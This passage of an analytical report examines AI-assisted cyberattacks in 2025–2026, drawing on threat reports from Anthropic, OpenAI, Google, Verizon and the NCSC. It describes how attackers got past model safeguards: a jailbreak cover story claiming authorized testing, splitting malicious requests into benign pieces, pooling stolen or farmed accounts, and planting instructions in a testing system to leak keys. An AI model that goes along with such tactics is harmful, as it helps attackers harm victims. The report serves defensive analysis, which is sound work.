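Claude graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, considering how much expertise the work required, how capably the user did it and whether their tools were custom-made. This grade counts toward the threat part of the score, so comparing it with the full score would partly compare it with itself. Guru and colleagues therefore removed the grade from the score before comparing the two.

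The correlation was r = 0.28. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rest of the score rose in perfect step with skill, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation that such a relationship accounts for:

0.28² ≈ 0.08

Differences in skill accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. If both measures followed bell curves, the more skilled of two randomly chosen accounts would score higher on the rest about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

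The number of techniques an attacker used was no better a guide to risk; its correlation with the risk score was 0.27. The group behind a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The number of techniques was not closely related to skill either. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

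This is likely because the model now supplies much of the skill. A person who could never have written disguised malware can ask for it. How they use the model matters more, as does whether they have built *scaffolding*, the surrounding code and tools that let a model carry out many steps of an attack by itself.

The true relationship between skill and danger may be stronger than 0.28, though. Claude could only infer skill from what it saw. An expert may write lazy prompts, and a beginner's impressive custom tools may be Claude's own work. Random errors of this kind weaken a correlation in a predictable way:

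observed r = true r × √(reliability of skill grade × reliability of remaining score)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is real rather than noise. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.56 would show up as 0.28. Guru and colleagues don't describe checking Claude's grades against human judgment, so it is hard to say how much noise lowered the correlation.

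Selection could also hide a relationship between skill and danger. Suppose investigators document an account only if the user seems skilled or the activity seems dangerous. Harmless beginners then drop out of the sample, and most of the remaining beginners are dangerous. Skill will look like a poor guide to danger even if it is a good one among attackers in general. Selection can also exaggerate the relationship. If careful experts get caught only when they do something dramatic, the experts in the sample will look more dangerous than experts usually are.

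The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that some of the best attackers may be missing from the study's data because they deliberately use open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The firm concludes that the data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

Guru and colleagues also removed the skill grade from everyone's score. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed (rank correlation 0.96). The skill grade therefore isn't what put those six at the top, but they may still have been skilled, because six experts who scored highly on everything else would also have kept their places. The group with the top score had built its own scaffolding, which takes some skill. The study's warning about unskilled attackers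 running expert-level systems is mostly a forecast.

Even with these doubts, the study gives developers good reason to stop treating low skill as a sign of low danger in cybersecurity. A company that investigates the most expert-looking accounts first will miss many of the accounts that Anthropic found most worrying. It would do better to look for requests that imply the user is already inside someone's network, and for long chains of actions with no person involved. Anthropic has expanded its classifiers to cover techniques common among high-scoring accounts, and is developing ways to detect autonomous attacks. Guru and colleagues expect signs that a user is already inside a network to become less useful for detection as more attackers use AI at that stage.

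Safeguards based on the activity also catch defenders. When Mishcon de Reya tested Anthropic's Fable model, the model's safeguards were broad enough to interrupt routine security work. Anthropic routes riskier requests that have legitimate uses through its trusted access program.

The finding may not apply to biological weapons. A model can write and run an exploit for a beginner, but it can't do their laboratory work, so the user's skill probably still matters more there. The study also provides little evidence about skill at jailbreaking, because its skill grade measures hacking ability.

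### What Verizon's breach data adds

Anthropic's records show what attackers wanted from Claude, but seldom what happened to the victims. Verizon can supply some of this missing information because it collects records of breaches from police forces, forensic firms, insurers and others. The records in its 2026 report run from November 2024 to October 2025 and overlap with Anthropic's data for about eight months.

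Verizon looked at the 837 entries in the Anthropic data that involved getting into a victim's systems. Phishing made up 44 percent of them and exploiting software flaws 32 percent. But the share of breaches that began with phishing stayed at 16 percent, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). That share might have grown if AI were making phishing much more effective against organizations, and Verizon suggests that better-written messages may not have raised the success rate. The evidence for this is modest, since the number of phishing breaches can rise while their share stays steady if other kinds rise too. Verizon's data also leaves out fraud against individuals, where AI could be helping more.

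Software flaws are more worrying because 31 percent of breaches began with one, up from 20 percent a year earlier, and they are now the most common way in. Attackers were asking Claude for help with exploits during some of the same months. But Verizon did not trace breaches to Claude accounts, so AI may have had little to do with the increase.

Verizon also tested whether attackers were using AI for unusual methods. For each technique in the Anthropic data, it counted how many malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalog use it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the entries involved a technique with one known tool or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers use familiar techniques faster and on a larger scale, and that defenders already know how to detect most of them.

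This gives developers a reason not to assume that the typical cyber attacker needs the model for something new. The evidence is weaker for exceptions, because a completely new technique would have no entry in the catalog. An agent that carries out 20 familiar steps in a few minutes would also count as familiar, though it may leave a victim no time to respond. Verizon warned that its assessment might be out of date by the time its report appeared. Guru and colleagues, who studied misuse of generally available models up to March 2026, likewise point to Claude Mythos Preview as a sign of where capabilities are going. That model can find and exploit flaws almost as well as the best human researchers.

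It is also unclear how often Claude helped. Verizon describes the typical attacker as having "researched or used AI assistance" in 15 techniques, so some of the 13,873 entries may be requests that Claude refused. A developer therefore can't count every entry as a safeguard failure.

### How many attackers there are

Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI for cyber operations is growing. That may be true, but their main figures are shares of a selected sample, and a share can rise while the total falls.

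Anthropic's overall ban totals don't settle the question, because they cover violations of all its rules, including its limits on which countries can use Claude. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, and later editions give 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The increase could come from more customers, stricter enforcement or better detection, so it is very weak evidence about hackers in particular.

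To get from the 832 accounts to the number of accounts that attackers used, a developer would need two more figures:

attackers' accounts = 832 ÷ (d × s)

Here d is the chance that Anthropic detects and bans an attacker's account, and s is the chance that a banned account has enough detail for the study. If d is 50 percent and s is 20 percent, attackers had 8,320 accounts. If both are 5 percent, they had 332,800. The study doesn't report d or s. The number of accounts also differs from the number of people, because one attacker may have dozens of accounts and a reseller relay can put hundreds of customers behind a single account.

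Anthropic could narrow the range considerably. Publishing the number of accounts it banned for cyber misuse would give s, and tests with red-teamers would give a rough estimate of d.

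## Cyber operations in developers' threat reports, 2025–2026

Threat reports follow single operations in detail, so they show more about how an attack unfolds than totals of banned accounts do. Between August 2025 and November 2026, the most serious reported cases went from one criminal working with a coding tool to software that broke into websites unsupervised. A developer that settled its assumptions about attackers in 2025 would have had to revise some of them within months, although others still hold.

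### One extortionist and one espionage group

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organizations in about a month, then threatened to publish it. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic labeled the criminal GTG-2002, short for "Generative Threat Group", its name for any person or group it has seen misusing AI.

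Claude searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and worked inside the victims' networks during the break-ins. It also made some of the decisions, including which data to take. It then used the stolen financial records to judge how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. The case study doesn't mention any payments.

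In a file of standing instructions, the criminal set out preferred methods and claimed that the work was authorized security testing. The cover story was a simple jailbreak, but writing down the methods took some knowledge of hacking. The case is therefore better evidence that one person could do a team's work than that a beginner could.

Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. Designing safeguards from observed misuse means responding after harm has occurred, and in this case the criminal had been attacking victims for a month before work on the classifier started.

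In November 2025, Anthropic exposed GTG-1002, the suspected state-sponsored group that later received the highest risk score in its study of banned accounts. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, the group's AI agents mapped targets, exploited vulnerabilities, moved through networks and analyzed the intelligence they collected. The company, which sells security products, treats the campaign as proof that an adversary no longer needs a human to piece information together. But it also notes that the AI followed a script, and a person had to write that script.

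### Three operations from 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published cases it had disrupted since December 2025. It found that the November campaign's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In most of the featured cyber operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

The most extensive operation was Russian espionage by GTG-20006, which Anthropic and public reporting both link to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

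Claude helped at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents kept rewriting it until the product no longer detected it. In the phishing campaigns, the operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

A human attacker may give up after a few failures, but an agent can keep trying for little more than the price of the computing. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can write them. It describes this happening with antivirus products, not with Claude's safeguards. Still, a developer whose safeguard relies on attackers giving up should assume that an agent may be making the attempts.

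GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, who used Claude around the clock to look for *zero-days* (software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about). One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also targeted about 50 organizations. It got into a retailer's production systems, copied student data from an education company and obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Its members did hands-on work only against victims in China and left foreign targets to the automated workflows.

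CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the exploit research to "two Chinese undergraduates". Anthropic makes the narrower claim that two of the operators were undergraduates. They studied at a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The zero-days were also only possible ones, although the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory.

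The third operation, GTG-50014, involved several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and demanding payment. One affiliate breached a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The same affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another case, an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

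The affiliates typically gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data from a list of targets, and let it work out how each system was organized. Anthropic thinks they often didn't understand those systems themselves. Some were also careless, and one exposed the address of a server used in the attacks. At an energy company, they boasted that they could control the chargers in customers' homes, though Anthropic reports this only as a claim.

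These thefts are too quick for slow monitoring, since one that takes three hours may be over before a reviewer sees the first alert. A ban can still protect later victims, because the affiliates went from one company to another, but protecting the first victim requires blocking requests as they arrive.

Two smaller operations show how much one attacker may attempt. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and the exploit worked on at least four websites. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously gone after hotel booking platforms, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach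 an unreleased Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

All of these attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable models, Fable and Mythos, and cites the safeguards on Mythos as a reason. The safeguards may well have helped, but attackers could also have lacked access, been satisfied with the other models or gone undetected.

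### Fewer people or less skill

Anthropic's main conclusion from these cases is that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. This combines two claims, and the evidence that attackers need fewer people is much better than the evidence that they need less skill.

A single hacktivist ran a campaign against several organizations for a month. One criminal did the same in 2025, and a few affiliates stole from hundreds of companies through their suppliers. Anthropic judges that campaigns like those in its 2026 cases would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

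It is less clear that the people involved were unskilled. One group probably worked for Russian intelligence, and another included students training for careers in hacking. The hacktivist built custom tools, though Claude may have written much of the code. The ShinyHunters affiliates who didn't understand their victims' systems are the best evidence that a model can replace skill during a break-in.

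Anthropic's August 2025 report gives a clearer example from outside hacking. North Koreans who had fraudulently obtained remote engineering jobs at technology companies kept those jobs, even though they seemed unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without Claude.

Developers should first revise their assumptions about the resources a cyberattack requires. A policy that sorts attackers by budget or staff will put some of them in too low a category, because two or three people can now run an operation that used to take a department. Anthropic also warns investigators that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, so a developer that doesn't design its safeguards to stop states can't assume it will avoid attacks as sophisticated as theirs.

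### Whether the developers disagree

OpenAI's October 2025 report was much less alarming. The company had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024, and found that attackers kept adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. Its three cyber cases involved a Russian-speaking malware developer, a set of Korean-language accounts and a Chinese-language group that wrote phishing messages and tools. OpenAI saw no new tactics and no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities.

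OpenAI's models refused clearly malicious requests. A Russian-speaking user instead asked for pieces of code that had legitimate uses and probably put them together elsewhere. Any safeguard that judges one request at a time is vulnerable to this approach, so OpenAI looks for patterns of behavior across many conversations.

Timing cannot fully explain the difference between the companies. Attackers had nearly another year to improve before Anthropic's 2026 report, but Anthropic published the extortion case two months before OpenAI's account.

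One likely factor is which product the attackers used. GTG-2002 used Claude Code to operate inside victims' networks. The Russian speaker in OpenAI's report used ChatGPT to write and fix code, and OpenAI's models didn't run any of the resulting tools. A company that mostly catches misuse of a chat service will see more cases of models advising attackers and fewer of models carrying out attacks.

The companies also measured different things. OpenAI asked whether attackers gained anything they couldn't get from public sources. Anthropic compares the speed, scale and depth of an operation with AI to those of the same operation without it. If a model helps a criminal who uses only well-known methods reach 17 organizations in a month instead of two, it has added nothing new by OpenAI's standard but has made the criminal far more dangerous by Anthropic's. Both assessments can be right, and Verizon's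 finding that attackers mostly asked Claude about familiar techniques is compatible with either.

Developers also choose which cases to publish, which makes the comparison even harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has seven case studies, covering scams, influence operations and suspicious approaches to people in the United States. None involves a network break-in, but that doesn't mean hackers had stopped using ChatGPT.

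Google's reports are a better guide to change over time because the same organization produced them all. They also cover more than misuse of Google's own models. The Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on the work of Mandiant, a Google unit that investigates break-ins, so it can find attacks that relied on another company's AI.

In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building AI agents to help develop malware and tools. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first and telling the software's maker.

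Google had high confidence that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit, but it didn't think the model was Gemini. The code contained tutorial-style explanations, textbook formatting and an invented severity score, all typical of a language model. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that one found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to do the programming. Google also argues that the flaw was a logic error, which language models are good at spotting and conventional scanning tools tend to miss, but careful human reviewers find such errors too.

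By September, Google had reported that a criminal group called TeamPCP had used an AI chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using Artex and similar tools, which let AI agents carry out security tests.

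On November 16, Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that monitored widely used software for security fixes, worked out the flaw each fix revealed, wrote an exploit and launched it. The targets appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites. Google inferred from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, but did not name a group or state.

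People did some of the work even in this case. A configuration file had instructions for entering the keys to the AI services, so somebody had to set up the system and either pay for access or steal it. Mancini (2026) reports in The Hill that Google's analysts put the overall threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This is hard to reconcile with a claim that no human took part, unless "fully automated" refers only to the break-in, not the preparation.

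Within nine months, Google's analysts went from noting early interest in agents to reporting an unattended attack. They may have looked harder for such attacks as the subject became more prominent, but that alone probably doesn't explain the change. OpenAI's 2025 account probably differs from the late 2026 reports mostly because of changes over time. Its difference from Anthropic's 2025 account probably has more to do with the companies' products and what each counted as help.

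### What outsiders can check

Developers choose which cases to publish, and all three companies have a commercial interest in how readers interpret them. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) warns about autonomous attacks and presents Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini to stop them. SecurityWeek notes that Google is on both sides of the conflict, because it develops a model that attackers use and works to shut them down. A story about an Anthropic model that can do the work of a hacking team is alarming, but it also advertises the model.

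Commercial motives can also make a report too reassuring. Anthropic writes that it disrupted the activity in every case it features, but it can only report operations it knows about. OpenAI's October report includes an estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. Because a developer's incentives can lead it to overstate or understate the threat from attackers, readers can't correct for them by discounting everything it reports.

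A more serious problem is that the part of a case that matters most for safeguards is the hardest to verify. Outsiders can sometimes confirm that an operation took place. Anthropic publishes technical traces, such as the internet addresses attackers used, which other companies can look for in their own records. Microsoft independently described how GTG-20006 reached hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi providers. OpenAI linked the Chinese-language accounts to groups that two security firms already tracked, partly because an email address behind one of the accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

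None of this establishes how much the AI contributed. A victim or a security firm can see the malware and the stolen files but not the attacker's conversations with a model. For example, the activity of the Korean-language accounts that OpenAI described overlapped with a known espionage campaign, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced that campaign's malware.

Developers have the opposite problem, because they can see the conversations but often not the results. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't verify what attackers did outside its platform. For one romance scam, its main evidence of the damage was the scammers' own messages to ChatGPT, which suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't confirm either figure. Claude Code's long records give Anthropic a better view, but attackers can still exaggerate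 what they have stolen.

Developers could ease these doubts without publishing anything that helps attackers. An independent investigator could read the conversations behind a few cases, compare them with the victims' records and report how much of the work the model did. Developers could also report how many other cases they considered for publication, so readers could see how unusual the published ones were.

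For now, developers should give the most weight to claims that outsiders could have contradicted, such as whether a campaign took place or who its victims were. Claims about how much of the work AI did deserve less weight, but still some, because the same pattern appears in reports by Anthropic and Google, which are competitors and use different sources.

### Evidence from governments and victims

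The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) hears from victims whichever AI model the attacker used, and it doesn't sell a model itself. On November 24, 2026, in the notice *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, it warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents run an attack. Most were built for authorized security testing. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organizations in several sectors. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to attackers combining these frameworks with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

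The NCSC found that the frameworks worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. They were noisy, which made them easy to detect, although the agency warned that future versions might be quieter.

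In Mancini's article, John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat group, says the attacks in the group's November report exploited unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale, but without "groundbreaking methods". His description supports Anthropic on speed and scale, and OpenAI on the absence of new methods. The NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), adds that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals. A developer therefore has more reason to revise its assumptions about attackers' number, resources and persistence than about their goals.

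The size of the rise is uncertain, since "marked" isn't a number. Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC launched its annual review on November 3, officials pointed to a surge in the number of flaws that software makers were finding, but experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The earlier and later statements may refer to different things, since AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total stays level. Victims' reports may also have taken a few weeks to reach the agency.

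Google has published figures, but they don't separate attacks that involved AI from those that didn't. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. If attackers exploited new flaws independently of each other, at a steady rate of 11 a month, the chance of seeing 22 or more in a given month would be

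P(X ≥ 22) ≈ 0.002

where X follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. This is about one month in 440, so chance is a poor explanation. The real probability is somewhat higher, because one group may exploit several flaws in the same campaign and August may have been the worst month.

A real increase could still have causes other than attackers' use of AI. Defenders were finding and fixing far more flaws, partly with AI's help, and may have noticed more exploitation while doing so. Some attackers may have hurried to use flaws they already knew about before someone patched them.

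The number of exploits in circulation is an even poorer measure. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, patched two vulnerabilities on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. Counting them would have greatly overstated the number of new attackers with a usable exploit.

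Identifying AI's role in a particular break-in is also prone to bias. Like developers' own files, outside data probably overrepresents crude attacks, because a noisy framework leaves traces that a careful hacker's use of a model may not. Victims may also wrongly blame AI for an attack because it was unusually fast. Artex, one of the noisy frameworks, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, so at least some serious attackers have adopted noisy tools.

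### How long an assumption from 2025 lasted

The dates of these reports can be used to estimate how long a design target based on 2025 observations would have stayed accurate. The estimate depends heavily on which part of its assumptions about attackers the developer had in mind.

| Assumption based on 2025 observations | Basis | First reported exception | Time until the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
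| Models write code and give advice but don't carry out attacks | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic's extortion case, August 2025 | None; it was already wrong |
| Only state-backed groups can run a campaign through AI agents | GTG-1002, November 2025 | Anthropic's lone hacktivist, spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| AI doesn't help attackers develop zero-day exploits | OpenAI, October 2025 | Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | 7 months |
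| A person directs every break-in | Anthropic, August 2025 | Google's November 2026 case, as told by Otto | 15 months |
| Attackers mostly exploit familiar weaknesses | OpenAI, October 2025 | None; Martin reports the NCSC still finding this in November 2026 | At least 13 months |

OpenAI didn't propose these as general rules. They are conclusions that a developer could reasonably have drawn from the cases available at the time.

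Assumptions about who could mount an advanced attack lasted about half a year, while the one about familiar weaknesses has held for more than a year. Some assumptions failed sooner than these times suggest, because the first exceptions happened before anyone reported them. An assumption can still be useful after one exception, though. A developer mainly concerned with ordinary intruders could have relied on the 2025 assumptions for longer than one trying to stop the most capable attackers.

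Delays use up much of the time for which an observation is valid. The useful life of a safeguard based on it is roughly

useful life = time the assumption holds − time to detect the attack − time to build the safeguard

If a developer's assumption about attackers holds for six months, but detection takes two months and building the safeguard takes three, the safeguard protects against those attackers for only one month. A developer that relies on other companies' threat reports may get no protection, because the reports can come out months after the activity they describe. Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, included activity the company had disrupted as early as December 2025.

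Faster detection and repair would help, but a developer can also plan for attackers it has not yet observed. If a safeguard takes three months to build and then has to last six months before the next revision, the developer should design it for the attackers expected nine months from now. Google reported attackers' early interest in AI agents nine months before it reported an attack that ran unattended.

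## Stolen accounts, resellers and the move to weaker models

An attacker who can't get a request past a classifier can often switch to a model with weaker safeguards or none. A new account lets the attacker keep trying after a ban, and somebody else's account hides the attacker's identity. In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers had not found a breakthrough way past the core security of frontier models. It also described a growing collection of tools for getting anonymous access to those models in bulk.

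A classifier still checks requests sent through a stolen account. Stolen accounts weaken bans and slow monitoring the most, because these work best when each account belongs to one person and has a history worth examining.

### Stolen keys

An *API key* is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so the developer knows which customer to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as that customer. A session token does much the same for someone who has logged in through a browser. A thief who steals either one takes over an honest customer's account history, and the thief's requests arrive mixed in with the customer's own.

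Anthropic found that a stolen key gives thieves something to sell, computing that somebody else pays for, and a way to hide who they are. GTG-50029, the lone hacktivist, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist built a scanner that searched public software packages for keys their owners had left inside, checked which ones worked and spread requests across them. The hacktivist targeted 42 organizations and broke into at least 14. Canceling one key would have done little to stop the campaign because the scanner could find more, and banning the account behind the key would have punished the person it was stolen from.

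GTG-50020, the criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model, started with a company that sells AI services. The attacker planted instructions in the company's automated testing system, which then gave the attacker its passwords and its keys for several AI providers. After that, the attacker's software ran on the victim's keys instead of the attacker's own. The later attacks on about 30 AI companies used the same method with small changes.

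None of the routes led to the unreleased model, and Anthropic reports that the attacker never got into its own systems. A stolen key normally gives a thief only what its owner could already use. Restricting who has access to a model is therefore a better defense against key thieves than banning them afterwards. But Anthropic has also seen groups try to reach restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programs. Every organization admitted to such a program is another place to steal access from, so the developer has to consider that organization's security as well as its intentions.

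Keys and tokens are easy to get. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data stolen from 5,871 computers and released on Telegram in August 2026. The data included 561 login tokens for Anthropic, of which 164 had not expired. That isn't many, but this was only one collection, and a small group of attackers needs only a few tokens.

Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that the average price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026. Some password-stealing malware now also searches for the settings files of coding assistants, which can contain keys in plain text. Google attributes the higher prices to demand, but prices would also rise if developers canceled stolen accounts faster and left fewer to sell. Sales figures could help distinguish these explanations, since stronger demand would increase the number of accounts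 sold and a shortage would reduce it.

Even good sales figures for stolen and resold accounts wouldn't show how many attackers there are, because many buyers probably just want a cheap subscription or live in a country where the company doesn't sell its models.

### Account farms and relays

An *account farm* creates accounts in bulk under false identities. Google saw UNC6201, a hacking group linked to China, try to use a free script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Its makers advertise that it can get past CAPTCHAs and text-message verification. Another group linked to China, UNC5673, used a program called Claude-Relay-Service to pool Google, Anthropic and OpenAI accounts.

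Pooling accounts weakens any safeguard that relies on evidence building up in one account. Suppose a developer investigates an account after ten suspicious questions, and an attacker needs answers to 60. An attacker with one account would come under investigation a sixth of the way through, but an attacker with 12 could ask five questions from each and never reach the limit. Slow monitoring can catch a weapons project that takes dozens of queries over several weeks, but only if the developer can link the queries across accounts.

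A reseller relay sends many people's requests through one account, so the account's history combines the activity of all the relay's customers. If a dangerous customer asks 60 questions and the others send 20,000 messages, that customer's questions make up 0.3 percent of the account's traffic. Banning the account cuts off every customer, but only until the operator moves them to another account.

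Using a relay takes very little skill, though running one takes some. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found API keys for sale on criminal forums where users were asking each other for help with basic setup. Some customers also become victims. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold cheap access to a different model that it passed off as Claude. Its software also stole the customers' real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

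Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from a country it doesn't serve. This should stop many people who invent an identity, but it is less reliable against a thief who uses a real person's. In its other frauds, GTG-50020 sent victims to fake verification sites that passed their details to a genuine identity check, then took over the session once the victim had completed the check. Anthropic doesn't report anyone doing this to get a Claude account, but the method would defeat a one-time check.

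### Copying Claude's outputs

The largest account pools that Anthropic has described belonged to companies that wanted to copy its models through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation is ordinary when the stronger model's owner agrees, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of doing it covertly since February 2026.

Operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the biggest campaign. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to them. They wanted Claude's written reasoning, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned their first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved to a second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several companies seem to have used the same proxy services.

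Dividing the number of exchanges by the number of accounts gives a rough idea of how busy each account was.

| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | 3 million in a day | 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 273 | 771,000 in 10 days | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 in 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | 5,380 | 300,000 in 10 days | 6 |

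These averages are approximate, and some accounts were surely busier than others. Still, an ordinary office worker might make six requests a day. A limit on each account's use could have slowed Alibaba but would hardly have affected Moonshot. Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind a group of proxy accounts and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one at a time.

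Outsiders can't check these figures, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But Google has reported similar campaigns to copy its own models, some of which exceeded 100 million prompts and used thousands of stolen or fraudulent accounts (Morris, *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*).

A large AI company can afford far more accounts than a criminal gang can, so these campaigns are better evidence of what the most capable attackers can do than of what typical attackers can do. But proxy services will sell to smaller customers too. The platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate regained access within days of a ban.

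Copying can also make other attackers more dangerous. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Several of the accused labs publish their models' weights, so some of what they copy may end up in models that anyone can download.

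### Did safeguards drive attackers away?

Anthropic found malicious cyber activity only on models other than Fable and Mythos, its best-guarded models. Attackers may have chosen the other models because they were easier to misuse. The lack of misuse found on Mythos is little evidence either way, because the general public can't use it. Fable is generally available, so it is a better test.

The best evidence that Fable's safeguards deterred anyone comes from Zhipu, another of the accused labs. Its researchers tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, but the safeguards made the results worse and they eventually gave up. They switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, and Anthropic says they did so specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic could see both the attempt and the reason for the switch, but this is only one case. It may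 not apply to someone breaking into a computer system, who may need only one good answer, while Zhipu needed many.

A second possibility is that most attackers did not need Fable. The operations Anthropic described relied on familiar methods, and the other models were good enough for attackers to break into dozens of organizations. GTG-50020 sought access to an unreleased model, which suggests that at least some attackers want something stronger, though that attacker may have hoped to sell the access.

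Some misuse of Fable may have gone undetected. Anyone who found a way past its safeguards would have good reason to use that method sparingly, and careful attackers are harder to catch on any model.

How much the absence of cases reveals depends on how many attackers would otherwise have used Fable. Let f be the chance that an attacker would have used it if its safeguards had been no stronger than those on Anthropic's other models. Anthropic's report describes six groups in its section on cyber operations. If they made their choices independently, the chance that none of them would have used Fable anyway is

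(1 − f)⁶

If f is 10 percent, the chance of finding no cases is 53 percent, so that result would be unsurprising even if the safeguards deterred nobody. If f is 50 percent, the chance is under 2 percent, and the safeguards would be a much more likely explanation. The true f may well be low, because Fable came out in 2026 and was available for only part of the period. But Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable by these six groups or anyone else, which is stronger evidence if its investigators looked at hundreds of other attackers.

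Anthropic could tell the explanations apart with data that it either has or could collect.

| Explanation | Evidence to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Safeguards deterred attackers | Many blocked requests on Fable, after which the same attackers turn to other models |
| Attackers didn't need Fable | Few attempts to misuse Fable, even by attackers with access, and few tasks that failed on other models |
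| Misuse went unseen | Red-teamers who secretly misuse Fable often escape notice, and outside tips identify accounts that Anthropic's tools missed |

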